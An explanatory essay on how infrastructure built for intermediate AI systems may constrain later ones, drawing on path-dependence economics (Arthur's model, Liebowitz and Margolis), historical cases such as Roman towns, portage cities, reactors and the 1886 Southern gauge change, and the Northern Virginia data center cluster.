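# How infrastructure built by intermediate AI systems constrains the options of later ones

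## Path dependence, lock-in and what AI systems leave behind

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on specialised chips, the data centers that house them, the power plants and transmission lines that supply the data centers, and the factories that make the parts. Much of this infrastructure outlasts the AI systems it was built for, because a developer may replace a model within months while a building or a power line lasts for decades. Economists use the term *path dependence* for outcomes that depend on the order of earlier events and not only on present costs and preferences. Researchers who study the long-term future of AI have adopted this term and a stronger one, *lock-in*.

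Suppose a company finishes training a system far more capable than any before it. Only some sites already have permits, and the power lines end at particular substations. The installed chips suit certain kinds of calculation, locks and guards protect some machines better than others, and factories are making what last year's customers ordered. People could pay to change any of these things, but until they do, the new system has to run on the existing infrastructure. How long do these constraints last, and how much do they determine?

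An *intermediate AI system* is one whose work, or the demand for it, leaves infrastructure that is still in place when a more capable successor arrives. Today's chatbots and coding agents are examples. A *later AI system* is that successor. The terms are relative, so a system that is later than one generation may be intermediate to the next.

The infrastructure can be built *for* AI, *with* AI or *by* AI. Most of it is built for AI, because AI needs it. Data centers are an example. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes AI as a primary driver of their current expansion. It cites a 2024 projection by the consultancy McKinsey that world data center demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI taking around 70 percent of capacity. People build a smaller part with AI, which does some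 of the design or planning. Google's engineers, for example, have used a machine-learning system to arrange components on the company's own AI chips. Infrastructure is built by AI when machines under AI control do the construction, but such machines currently do only parts of the work. The American power company AES has a robot called Maximo that uses computer vision to lift solar panels into position, but human crews still work around it and human managers decide where the solar farm goes.

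Whether infrastructure was built for AI or by AI affects who could have chosen differently. Investors, utility planners and local officials are all involved in a data center built for AI, and any of them might have refused. Far fewer people would be involved in a factory that machines designed, built and ran.

### Why early choices can stick

The simplest reason earlier infrastructure constrains later AI systems is that equipment lasts. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert calls this the most trivial form of the effect. An owner keeps an obsolete machine because the purchase money is already spent and running it costs less than buying a new one. This kind of persistence ends when the machine wears out.

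Two other conditions, which Puffert takes from the economist Paul David, can make a choice last beyond that point. The first is technical interrelatedness, which means that parts have to fit one another. Owners rarely replace everything at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones, and a railway gauge can outlast all the original rails and wagons. The second is increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, perhaps because producers learn to make it better or because users benefit from making the same choice as others.

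An AI chip is expensive, but its owner will probably replace it within several years. The replacement has to fit the building's power supply and cooling, and the building has to fit the substation. If an early choice lasts, it may well be because new equipment has to fit what is already there.

### Arthur's model

The best-known mathematical treatment of increasing returns is a 1989 article by the economist W. Brian Arthur. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out an earlier version of the model. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be type R, which naturally prefers A, or type S, which naturally prefers B. Each adopter chooses whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and then keeps it.

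Some invented numbers illustrate the mechanism. Suppose n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people who have already adopted options A and B. A type R adopter gets 10 + n(A) from A and 7 + n(B) from B, while a type S adopter gets 7 + n(A) from A and 10 + n(B) from B. Each type therefore starts out valuing its preferred option by 3 more than the other, and each previous adopter of an option adds 1 to its value for both types.

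The first R to arrive compares 10 with 7 and picks A. The first S, if nobody has adopted anything yet, picks B for the same reason. People follow their tastes as long as the two options stay close. But an S will pick A instead when 7 + n(A) is greater than 10 + n(B), which happens once A leads by at least 4 adopters. From then on, R picks A out of taste and S picks A because more people have adopted it, so the lead can only grow. The same happens with B if it gets 4 ahead.

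| A's lead over B | What an R gains by picking A over B | What an S gains by picking A over B | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −3 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 75% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 100% |

At a lead of exactly 3, an S is indifferent, and in the table anyone indifferent is assumed to follow their natural preference. The last column comes from an old result about gamblers who play until one of them is broke. With barriers at 4 and −4, the chance of reaching 4 first is (current lead + 4)/8. One early arrival therefore moves that chance from 1/2 to 5/8.

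Lock-in, which happens when one side gets 4 ahead, takes 16 adopters on average. Before then, each adopter moves the lead up or down by 1 with equal probability. If the lead is d, its square after the next arrival is either (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², and the average of those is d² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by 1 per adopter on average, from 0 at the start to 16 at lock-in. The average time to lock-in drops to 12 adopters if indifferent adopters choose at random, as they do in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition that treats the process as a random walk.

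Suppose eight people, four R and four S, arrive one at a time. If the four R come first, A leads by 4 before any S arrives, and all eight adopt A. If the four S come first, all eight adopt B. The people, their tastes and the payoffs are the same in both cases. If R and S alternate, A and B get four adopters each and neither has locked in yet. But if people kept arriving forever, the chance of that balance lasting would be zero.

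Arthur drew four conclusions about markets with increasing returns. The winner need not be the better technology. An observer who knows everyone's preferences and all the payoffs still cannot predict which technology will win. Small early events do not average out. After lock-in, modest policy measures stop working. In the example, once A leads by 10, a subsidy must exceed 7 to bring an S back to B and 13 to move an R, and both figures rise by 1 with each further adopter. A subsidy below the threshold has no effect, and one large enough to move everybody risks driving A out.

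None of this follows when returns diminish. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. As the leading technology gets more expensive, its competitor becomes more attractive, and the market settles into a predictable split. He expected most ways of generating electricity to behave like this. AI infrastructure seems to have both increasing and diminishing returns. A chip becomes more useful as more programmers learn to use it, but a region gets crowded and expensive when every developer wants the same spare grid capacity. An industry's fast growth is not enough evidence that its returns are increasing.

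The model's other assumptions fit AI loosely at best. Arthur assumes many small adopters who cannot wait, and technologies that nobody owns or promotes. But a handful of very large companies buy most AI chips, plan years ahead, and in some cases own the technology in question. The model proves that the order of adoption can decide an outcome, but it takes evidence to show that it did so in a given case.

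### When is it a mistake?

Much of the argument over path dependence has been about harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis ranked three claims about path dependence by degree and complained that other writers had conflated them.

*First-degree* path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects, which need not leave anyone worse off. For example, a manufacturer picks a system for powering its machinery, knowing that the choice will bind the plant for decades and taking that into account. In *second-degree* path dependence, people regret the choice and find it costly to undo, but it was not an error because nobody could have known at the time that it would turn out badly. *Third-degree* path dependence is the strong claim that the outcome is worse than an available alternative, and that people failed to take a feasible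 path to the better outcome even though somebody knew, or could have known, that it was better.

For a data center, the first degree might be an arbitrary choice between two equally good sites. The second might be a cooling system that suited every chip on the market until engineers invented a different kind. In the third, the developer would choose a design despite knowing before construction that another would serve better over the building's life, even after counting all the costs of arranging it.

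Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are everywhere. They argue that the third is rare, and they make the case with another of Arthur's examples. In this one all adopters have the same tastes. Option A pays 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions; option B pays only 4 at first but gains 3. The first arrival takes A, which makes A better still for the second, and B never gets started, even though it pays more once adoptions pass thirty. Over a hundred adopters, the payoffs as Puffert prints them add up to 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which does not change the ranking.)

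Liebowitz and Margolis reply that someone would see a chance to profit. A person who knows that B will be worth more can buy the rights to B, subsidise the first users and recover the loss from later ones. Their example is two towns that compete for firms, each becoming more valuable as firms cluster there. The landowner in the better town can afford larger inducements to the first arrivals because the eventual rents will be higher. Avoidable harm can persist only if someone knows enough to see the better path but is unable to profit from it, while ordinary adopters see only their own next payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis call those conditions very restrictive.

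Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical example is the home video recorder. They dispute the claim, still made in the online exposition of Arthur's model, that the market locked in VHS even though it was the inferior technology. Sony put its Betamax on sale in April 1975, and VHS machines reached American shops under the RCA brand only in the summer of 1977. Sony's early lead should have decided the contest, but the VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, buyers wanted long recordings, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. By the middle of 1979 it was doing so by more than two to one. On this evidence, a two-year lead did not lock in a format that buyers liked less, at least while few homes had a video recorder.

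Puffert answers that the interesting cases usually involve poor foresight, which is normal for new technology in untested markets. If neither suppliers nor adopters can tell which option will be better in the long run, nobody knows which one to buy up. He adds that path dependence also determines who wins and who loses, which the three degrees leave out.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection seriously weakens the claim that markets regularly get stuck with bad technology, but it has less bearing on the question about AI. Under their rule, if leaving a path would cost more than it gains, then staying is efficient and there is nothing to remedy. That may be so, but a town with a gas plant built for an AI developer, or a government that wants to inspect machines nobody designed for inspection, still has fewer affordable choices than before, regardless of the effect on total wealth. First-degree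 and second-degree path dependence are enough to cause this. The market remedy also requires that the people who would gain from a change can pay for it, and some of the people who will live with this infrastructure are children or not yet born.

### From path dependence to lock-in

In Arthur's model, lock-in has an exact meaning, because once one option leads by 4, the other's chance falls to zero. Lock-in outside models is never that exact, and *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it in terms of probabilities. A feature of the long-term future locks in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities still have a real chance. Human extinction is one of the paper's examples. The definition was written for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task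 at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but it applies more widely.

Under this definition, lock-in requires the range of likely outcomes to shrink, but things can still change. For example, in Arthur's table the two outcomes are equally likely at a lead of 0, while at a lead of 3 one of them has an 87.5 percent chance. The definition gives no cut-off, so we can't use it to determine whether the market has locked in at 3.

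In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that lock-in is a matter of degree. He thinks Finnveden and colleagues have the best available definition, and that on their definition lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary. He also rejects the everyday notion of lock-in as a state that nobody *can* leave, because the central cases include rulers who are free to change their society but indefinitely choose not to. The same reasoning applies to an owner who could tear down a power plant but never will.

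MacAskill asks the broader question of whether anything people do now can make the very distant future better, or whether all such effects fade over time. He says that answering the sceptic requires finding effects that meet three conditions. They must be path dependent, meaning that they could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way. They must be extremely persistent, lasting in expectation for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation. And they must predictably influence the expected value of the future, so that someone today has grounds for calling the change good or bad.

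Ordinary infrastructure can easily meet the first condition. It does badly on the second, because a data center may last for decades while civilisation might last for millions of years. If buildings and power lines matter on that scale, it will be because they helped to bring about something more durable, such as a lasting concentration of power. The third condition is also difficult, because it is much easier to predict that a power plant will still be running in twenty years than to predict whether the world will be better or worse for it. A case can therefore matter a great deal by the ordinary standard, measured in decades, while falling far short of MacAskill's.

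### The price of leaving and the value of waiting

A *switching cost* is the money, time and output lost in moving from one option to another. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how these costs tie customers to a supplier and give it power over them, which is why firms compete so hard to be a customer's first supplier, for example with introductory offers. Switching costs can also make it sensible to keep an inferior machine. Suppose an old power plant costs 6 per unit of electricity to run, while a new one would cost 4 to run and 3 to build. If the old design also cost 3 to build, anyone starting from nothing would choose the new one, at a total of 7 rather than 9. But an owner who already has the old plant keeps it, because running it costs 6 and replacing it would cost 7.

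*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea in this form goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it for a tract of land. Development is irreversible, but an owner who preserves the land for now can still choose either use next period, after learning which is worth more. Option value is how much more the owner can expect to gain by choosing the later use then instead of today.

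Suppose a developer can build a site around design X, which is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, or around a flexible design that is certain to be worth 50. If the developer must decide today, X is the better bet, with an average value of 60. If the developer can first find out how X performs, the result is 100 half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 75. The option value of waiting is therefore 15. The developer should wait if a year's delay reduces the value by 10, but build X now if it reduces the value by 20.

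Waiting has this extra value only if information arrives in the meantime, as Fisher notes. The situation can also change during the wait. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis that uses the older name for this value, gives the example of climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the warming that occurs during a delay is also irreversible. Similarly, a developer that waits may lose its place in the queue for a grid connection, and a government that waits may find that others have already built.

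### What to ask of a particular case

Three questions follow for any site, chip, power plant or factory that an intermediate AI system leaves behind.

To tell whether the course persists, one has to look past the life of the original equipment, or past the point where the original reason for the choice disappeared. Persistence alone is weak evidence of path dependence. A data center district might keep growing because it was the best location all along, in which case any order of events would have led there. A claim of path dependence also needs some reason to think that a different start would have led to a different outcome.

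A more capable AI system might run mostly on power, chips and materials inherited from earlier systems, or its developers might build new supplies fast enough that the inherited ones hardly matter. Which happens depends on how large the existing stock is, who owns it, and how long new construction takes.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of AI's future in which each development strengthens the last and society never pushes back. He counts path dependence and lock-in among the mechanisms that can redirect the course of AI, along with political mobilisation and the opposition it provokes. He also cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through. Infrastructure changes how hard it is to make that choice, so an analysis of each case should establish who can still refuse or reverse course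 and what they would have to give up.

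## Roman towns, railway gauges and nuclear reactors as historical tests

New infrastructure often goes up where old infrastructure stands. This may be because the old attracted the new, or because the site suits both. Economists have tried to separate the two explanations by studying cases where one cause disappeared. In some, a disaster destroyed the old infrastructure but not the site. In others, a new technology made the site's original advantage worthless.

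People built these towns, railways and reactors without AI, so the cases can show how inherited infrastructure constrains later choices, but not how strongly it will constrain AI systems. The evidence on towns and railways is quantitative, while the evidence on reactors is mainly historical narrative, which makes it harder to say what would have happened otherwise.

### Towns that outlived their purpose

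Under Roman rule, Britain and France had similar networks of towns. Then the western empire collapsed. In 16 of Roman Britain's main towns, the number of occupied rooms in private buildings fell by about 90 percent between the early fourth century and the early fifth, and reached zero a few decades later. From about 450 to 600, Britain had no functioning towns. Many French towns shrank but survived under new rulers, the Franks. Michaels and Rauch (2014), in *Resetting the Urban Network*, use this difference as a natural experiment. When towns returned to Britain, people could choose the sites afresh, while much of France still had its Roman towns.

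Their model explains how a town can stay in a bad place. Workers produce more at a site with a natural advantage, such as a harbour, and more if they work in a town. If the natural advantage is worth 2 and the town 3 (the numbers are invented), each worker in a town on the best site produces 5. If trade routes change and the natural advantage moves to an empty site nearby, a worker who stays produces 3, while one who moves there alone produces 2. Everyone stays, although each would produce 5 if they all moved together. If the town stops functioning, workers lose the benefit of staying, so they move to the better site and a new town forms there. If working in a town were worth only 1, no disaster would be necessary, because each worker would gain by leaving.

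To test this on real towns, Michaels and Rauch divided Britain and France into one-kilometre squares and marked 74 Roman towns in Britain and 167 in France. They then calculated how much more likely a later town was to appear within 5 kilometres of a Roman town than near a site without one, since some later towns would be near Roman ones by chance. Between 700 and 1700, a Roman site was about 7 to 13 times as likely as other sites to have a later town nearby in Britain, and about 20 to 40 times as likely in France. Today, only 3 of Britain's 20 largest cities are near Roman town sites, compared with 16 of France's 20 largest.

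Town locations were about as stable in Britain as in France from the Iron Age to the Roman period, and again from 1200 to 1700, which suggests that British towns were not generally more likely to move. The gap also remains when Michaels and Rauch compare Britain only with northern France, which resembles it more closely.

Staying on Roman sites seems to have slowed towns' growth. Roman towns depended on roads, but in the Middle Ages the roads decayed and boats improved, so access to the sea became more valuable. Medieval towns in Britain were about two and a half times as likely as Roman ones to be on the coast or on a navigable river leading to it. In France the share of towns with such access hardly changed. In both countries, towns with access to the sea in 1200 grew almost 10 percent faster per century over the next 600 years.

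Michaels and Rauch calculate that if every French town with at least 5,000 people in 1200 had had access to the sea, the towns' total population in 1800 would have been 23 to 29 percent higher. A more realistic calculation, which counts only towns that had a suitable site within 25 kilometres, gives a gain of 10 to 12 percent. These figures don't subtract the cost of moving, and some of the extra people might have come from other towns, so the loss to France as a whole was probably smaller. The French also partly remedied the problem without moving the towns, by building canals. Those begun between 1200 and 1800 still run for more than 1,880 kilometres.

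French towns had walls, churches and landowners, any of which might have kept people there. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied whether a city can persist without a valuable old asset. They looked at American cities that grew up at portages, places where traders had to carry boats or cargo overland around an obstacle. Many of these places are on the *fall line*, where rivers in the south-eastern United States pass their last rapids before the sea.

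Richmond, Virginia, is typical. Tobacco growers upriver sent their crop down the James River in canoe-like boats, and ocean-going ships couldn't get past the falls to meet them. Trade at the falls attracted other commerce and then banking. In the nineteenth century, canals and railways removed the need to stop there, but the city remained.

Census records show the old trade disappearing. The average fall-line county's share of all the water-transport jobs along its river fell from 13.1 percent in 1880 to 2.6 percent in 1930. Yet population density along these rivers still peaks near the fall line today. Other places on the same river are a good comparison because they have the same water and much the same terrain.

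City sizes also fit the explanation. A portage with more land upstream once had more farmers to trade with. In Georgia, Augusta has a large upstream area and is now about ten times the size of Louisville, which has a small one. The Mississippi carries so much water across the fall line that no rapids form, and there is no city at that point.

Bleakley and Lin considered two reasons why the portage cities might have lasted. The cities may have inherited something large and durable, such as housing, that was still worth using. Or people and firms may want to be near one another and need to agree on a place, in which case an existing city is the obvious choice even though several sites would do.

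Portage cities don't have the unusually large amounts of old housing that would be expected if it were the reason. Only a small share of their present housing dates from before the portages became obsolete, a smaller share than in the rest of the sample. Housing prices are about the same as in other places of similar density. Proxies for transport infrastructure and social ties gave no better explanation. Bleakley and Lin favour the second reason, though they can't rule out some important asset they failed to measure. In a later paper, excerpted in the think tank Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, they argue that leftover capital cannot explain this kind of persistence.

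Allen and Donaldson's *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy* provides other evidence for long persistence. It fits a model to American data from 1800 to 2000 and finds that the effects of small historical shocks can last for centuries.

The portage cities are therefore good evidence of path dependence, but not of harm. Bleakley and Lin do not estimate what the country loses by having a city at Richmond rather than elsewhere along the James, and the loss may be close to zero.

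### Bombed cities that grew back

Cities can outlast nearly all their original buildings, and the bombing of Japan in the Second World War tests whether they can also survive losing many at once. American bombers destroyed almost half the structures in 66 Japanese cities, about 2.2 million buildings, and killed around 300,000 people. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein studied 303 Japanese cities that had more than 30,000 inhabitants in 1925. About four-fifths of these cities had escaped almost untouched. This allowed them to compare cities with very different amounts of damage.

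They measured how much of its wartime population loss, relative to other cities, each city later regained. To separate the effect of bombing from other causes of growth or decline, they used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to predict each city's growth from 1940 to 1947. They then estimated how this predicted growth affected growth from 1947 to 1960. The estimated coefficient was −1.05, where 0 would mean that the losses were permanent and −1 that the cities had made them up completely.

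The Americans might have bombed faster-growing cities more heavily, which would make the recovery look more complete than it was. After allowing for growth before the war, Davis and Weinstein estimated that the cities had recovered about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 (a coefficient of −0.76) and all of it by 1965 (−1.03). Government rebuilding money explains little of this recovery. In the four cities with the heaviest destruction, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, while their populations grew by 55 to 96 percent.

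Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to their prewar growth trends, although Hiroshima took somewhat longer than other cities. Most people who left the bombed cities were refugees, and the cities may have recovered simply because these people went home. But returning refugees cannot fully explain Hiroshima's recovery, because the bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of its population.

This result can support two claims. The pattern of cities was extremely persistent, since it survived the loss of half the buildings, but the buildings can't have kept it in place, because people came back after the buildings were gone. Both claims are true if something else determines where people live, and the dispute is over what that is.

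Davis and Weinstein think that geography mostly determines where cities are and that history has little influence. Plains, rivers and harbours were as useful after the Second World War as before. They also show that Japan's most densely populated regions in the year 725 were largely the same as in 1998, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean an identical order).

However, the bombing left more than geography intact. Michaels and Rauch point out that when a modern city burns, people still own the land, and the city may still be part of a transport network. In post-Roman Britain, nobody upheld the old property rights. Bleakley and Lin add that sites vary more in quality in Japan than in the flat country around many American portages, so Japanese cities may have had fewer good alternatives.

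We can't use the Japanese evidence alone to separate the effect of geography from that of these other inheritances, because the bombs removed neither. The American portages are more informative because the cities stayed after their natural advantage disappeared. If the same holds for AI infrastructure, a data center's land rights and power connections may influence where its successor goes more than the building does.

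### From submarines to power stations

Like a town, a technology can have a head start even if the people who gave it that start wanted it for something else. Most nuclear power stations use *light-water reactors*, in which ordinary water carries the heat away. The main early rivals used gas or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to Nuclear Engineering International, in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

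Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and spent heavily on developing it for submarines. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, the first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used a type of reactor that Westinghouse was already building for those submarines. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and the government offered them money and research support. So when a civilian market appeared, light water already had a large lead. Cowan presents this history as an example of the increasing returns in Arthur's model.

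The Navy's part in this is easier to establish than the claim that the world got a worse reactor. Cowan reports that engineers ranked light water below other technologies, but a ranking depends on what the reactor is for. A submarine needs a compact one, while a power company cares more about the cost of electricity over several decades. A fair test would also compare the designs after similar investment and operating experience, but no such comparison is available because light water took an early lead.

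The history of rival reactor designs gives only mixed evidence. France began with its own gas-cooled reactors and abandoned them for light water in 1969. Britain persisted with gas cooling, but its Dungeness B station, begun in 1965, supplied no electricity until 1983, and Britain later chose light water for Sizewell B. These cases count against gas cooling, but light water had received years of American support by the time France switched, and some of Britain's trouble may have come from building a design few people had experience with. Canada's heavy-water reactors have supplied commercial power for decades, so at least one alternative was workable. None of this shows that a different start would have given the world cheaper or safer electricity.

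*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* also argues that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. It attributes the dominance of light-water reactors to American politics, the interests of the nuclear industry and accumulated know-how. The argument is plausible, but it compares an existing reactor with one that engineers never finished, and designs often look better before anyone has to build and run them.

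In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the reactors are a clear case of first-degree path dependence and perhaps of second-degree, but there is too little evidence to call them third-degree, an avoidable mistake. The case is still a useful precedent for AI, because the builders of power stations inherited a solution developed for submarines, mostly in the form of designs, skills and suppliers.

### How the South changed its railways in two days

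On May 31 and June 1, 1886, railroads across the American South changed the gauge, or distance between the rails, on 13,000 miles of track, although gauge is a common example of a standard that is hard to change. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) explains how the railroads did it and who gained.

The first American railroads served local needs, and their engineers chose various gauges because few people expected the lines to form a national network. By the 1880s nearly all the country outside the South used a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, while most Southern track was 5 feet wide. Where the gauges met, crews lifted each car with a steam hoist and exchanged its wheel assemblies. This required extra workers and yards full of spare wheels, and it caused long waits. Cars with mismatched wheel assemblies had to run slowly and sometimes risked tipping over on curves.

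The railroads held a planning meeting in February 1886. In the weeks before the change, they prepared the track and took some of their cars and locomotives out of service to adjust them. Traffic stopped on the evening of May 30. Workers then moved one rail on each line 3 inches inwards, and trains were running again by midday on June 1. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to use both. The proportion of Southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

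The work was cheap mainly because little had to change. The railroads kept their routes, stations, rails and land, and their bridges and tunnels were still wide enough because the new track was narrower. Two large railroads had already converted, in 1881 and 1885, so the others had an example to copy.

Gross estimates the total cost at no less than $1.2 million, or about $31 million in 2019 prices. One of the largest companies, the Louisville & Nashville, spent the equivalent of 37 percent of its net income for the year. A smaller railroad spent nearly twice as much per mile, but its total bill was only about 1.6 times its yearly spending on hoists and transfer crews. It could expect to recover the money in less than two years, even without new traffic.

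Southern railroads didn't all convert earlier, even though conversion paid well, because the gains were much larger if neighbouring railroads changed together. A railroad on the edge of the South that converted alone would only move the break in gauge to the other end of its line, and one in the interior would create a second break. Gross's model therefore has two stable outcomes: everybody converts or nobody does. The same difficulty kept workers in the badly placed town.

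The Southern railroads had an unusual advantage in changing gauge because most of them belonged to a cartel, which set prices, divided traffic among its members and had its own staff. They could agree on a gauge and a date at its meetings, and fixed prices let them keep the savings from conversion. In Gross's model, competing railroads would have had to pass those savings on to their customers and could not have recovered the cost of converting.

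The cartel may not have been necessary, since railroads elsewhere in the country had already converged on the standard gauge. Gross thinks the South might have followed without it, though perhaps later and more gradually.

The South gave up a wider gauge for a narrower one because the rest of the country used it, not because it was technically better. Engineers still disagree about the best gauge, but according to Gross they tend to prefer one wider than the standard for its speed, stability and carrying capacity. The pressure to match other railways, which had made it easy for the South to abandon its regional standard, also made the national standard harder to challenge.

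### What could move, and who could move it

A place or standard is hard to replace when people use it to coordinate with one another. This was true of the portage cities, and it may help explain why Roman towns survived in France, where bishops continued to govern the church from some of them. Missionaries who went to Britain around 600 also aimed first for the old Roman towns, but power had often already moved elsewhere, so they had to put their bishops in the new centres.

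Durable objects matter most when they still do a job that would take a lot of work to redo. London had no functioning town from about 450. Trade revived about 150 years later at an undefended settlement a few kilometres outside the Roman walls. In the ninth century, Viking raids drove the population back inside the walls, which had stood without a town for about four centuries and now helped determine where the new one would be.

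Complementary investments can keep a technology in use or lead to its replacement. Light-water reactors benefited from trained engineers and established manufacturers, which a rival design would have lacked. For southern railways, the most important complement was the rest of the country's network, so every mile of standard track built elsewhere gave them more reason to convert. Judging whether an AI developer will keep an old chip or power system therefore requires knowing which option the surrounding equipment favours, as well as how much equipment there is.

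The number of people who must agree to a change also matters. No inhabitant of a French town could move the whole town to the coast. The US Navy could choose a reactor almost alone, but once manufacturers and power companies had built an industry around it, no single buyer could easily reverse the choice, so reversing a choice can take far more people than making it. An AI developer that owns an entire site can rebuild what is there on its own authority, but it needs other people's agreement to move a transmission line or change a standard that its suppliers share. A later AI system that was good at planning and negotiating among many owners might make such changes easier.

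Those who can organise a change may also keep most of the benefit. Gross compared freight on 52 routes into the South before and after the railroads changed their gauge over two days. On the shorter routes, where avoiding the hoists cut the cost of the journey by the largest proportion, the railroads' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 percent, at the expense of steamships. But the cartel charged merchants almost the same rates as before, and total shipments did not measurably increase. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville had risen about 17 percentage points more than expected from the market's movements.

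## Data centers in Northern Virginia and Abilene

Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, and already did in 2016, years before the first popular chatbots. AI developers inherited this cluster, which people built for the internet, then for cloud computing, and only recently for AI. Later developers may inherit the Stargate campus at Abilene, in West Texas, which its developers designed for AI from the start and put far from the Virginia cluster.

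Most of the evidence on Northern Virginia comes from measurements, although the forecasts come from models. The Abilene data centers are too new to have much history, so predictions of what will last there have to rely on contracts and on how long similar equipment lasts elsewhere.

### An exchange, then fiber, then power lines

An internet exchange is a place where separate networks connect and pass traffic to one another. In 1992 several companies in Northern Virginia built one called MAE-East, and a year later the National Science Foundation made it one of four official access points, according to *A Brief History of the Internet in Northern Virginia* (2015), on the blog TaoSecurity. A company with machines nearby could reach many networks over short cables, so each company that moved there gave others more reason to follow.

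America Online (AOL), then the dominant dial-up internet provider, moved to Loudoun in 1996 and laid a lot of fiber-optic cable around its campus. In 1998 the exchange moved to Ashburn, in the same county. Route Fifty's *Virginia built the digital capital of the world. Can governance keep pace?* (2026) describes how the exchange joined some of the region's first "carrier-neutral" buildings, where competing networks could connect to one another. Equinix, a start-up that housed other firms' data, was one of the companies running such buildings.

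The dot-com crash left Loudoun with empty buildings and unused fiber, which the county later offered to cloud companies. Amazon opened its first data center in the region in 2006 (Inside Climate News, *How did this state become the data center capital of the world?*, 2025). In 2008 the state exempted data center equipment from sales tax. That year the housing crash cost Loudoun about a third of its tax base, and its economic development director, Buddy Rizer, began flying around the country to recruit companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. He told NOTUS that he could offer them land, power, vacant buildings and AOL's fiber (*How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’*).

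The industry also benefited from an obscure ruling in 2000, when the county's zoning administrator decided that data centers counted as offices. Landowners in some areas could then build them "by right", without a vote of the elected board. The D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* cites a paper by Mike Turner, now the board's vice chair, who writes that the county did not change its land-use plan from 2001 to 2019, or update its zoning rules to match until 2023, and that the industry grew from almost nothing to maturity in those two decades.

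Power lines came last, because the early buildings needed little electricity. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that most data centers built in the past draw only 1 or 2 megawatts, while new requests for grid connections generally exceed 100 and can approach 1,000. According to Turner in *Promises and Perils of AI* (Turner, Dietz and Patole, 2026), Loudoun County's data center floor space grew from 8.8 million square feet in 2016 to 53 million in 2025, and the county's power consumption rose from about 1 gigawatt in 2018 to 5.33 in 2025. In 2022 the regional grid operator, PJM Interconnection, told the local utility, Dominion Energy, that its plans for new infrastructure were insufficient. Dominion announced six new transmission lines for the county the following year.

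Elena Schlossberg, a resident of neighboring Prince William County, learned in 2014 that a power line would cross her land because Amazon was building a data center nearby. She had little chance of refusing, because a utility can use eminent domain, the legal power to take land in return for compensation. Amazon's choice of site therefore constrained people who had no part in it.

Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist who studies where data centers go, told Inside Climate News that the outcome in Northern Virginia was "really not a surprise", given the cheap empty land beside Dulles airport and the easy internet connections. Of these advantages, only the connections depended on history. The exchange can't have been enough to create the cluster, since there were three other official access points and none of them produced one this large. The best argument for path dependence, rather than simply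 a good location, is that the cluster survived the decline of the companies that started it. AOL declined, and cloud companies moved into buildings that the internet companies had left, much as the portage cities kept growing after boats no longer had to stop there.

### How large the cluster is, and what Loudoun lives on

Virginia had 6,247 megawatts of data centers in operation in June 2025, another 2,610 under construction and 24,103 planned, Inside Climate News reports, citing the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Developers often plan more than they build, so the planned figure is a poor forecast. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University's CARE, puts Northern Virginia alone at about 4,900 megawatts.

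Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion in tax from data centers in its 2027 budget year, which is 45 percent of its $2.9 billion in local taxes. *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), by the local group Loudoun Coalition, gives the same share and attributes 69 percent of the growth in tax revenue to data centers. *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025) gives 38 percent, but for an earlier year and as a share of the county's whole General Fund. The data centers that produced that 38 percent cover less than 3 percent of the county's land.

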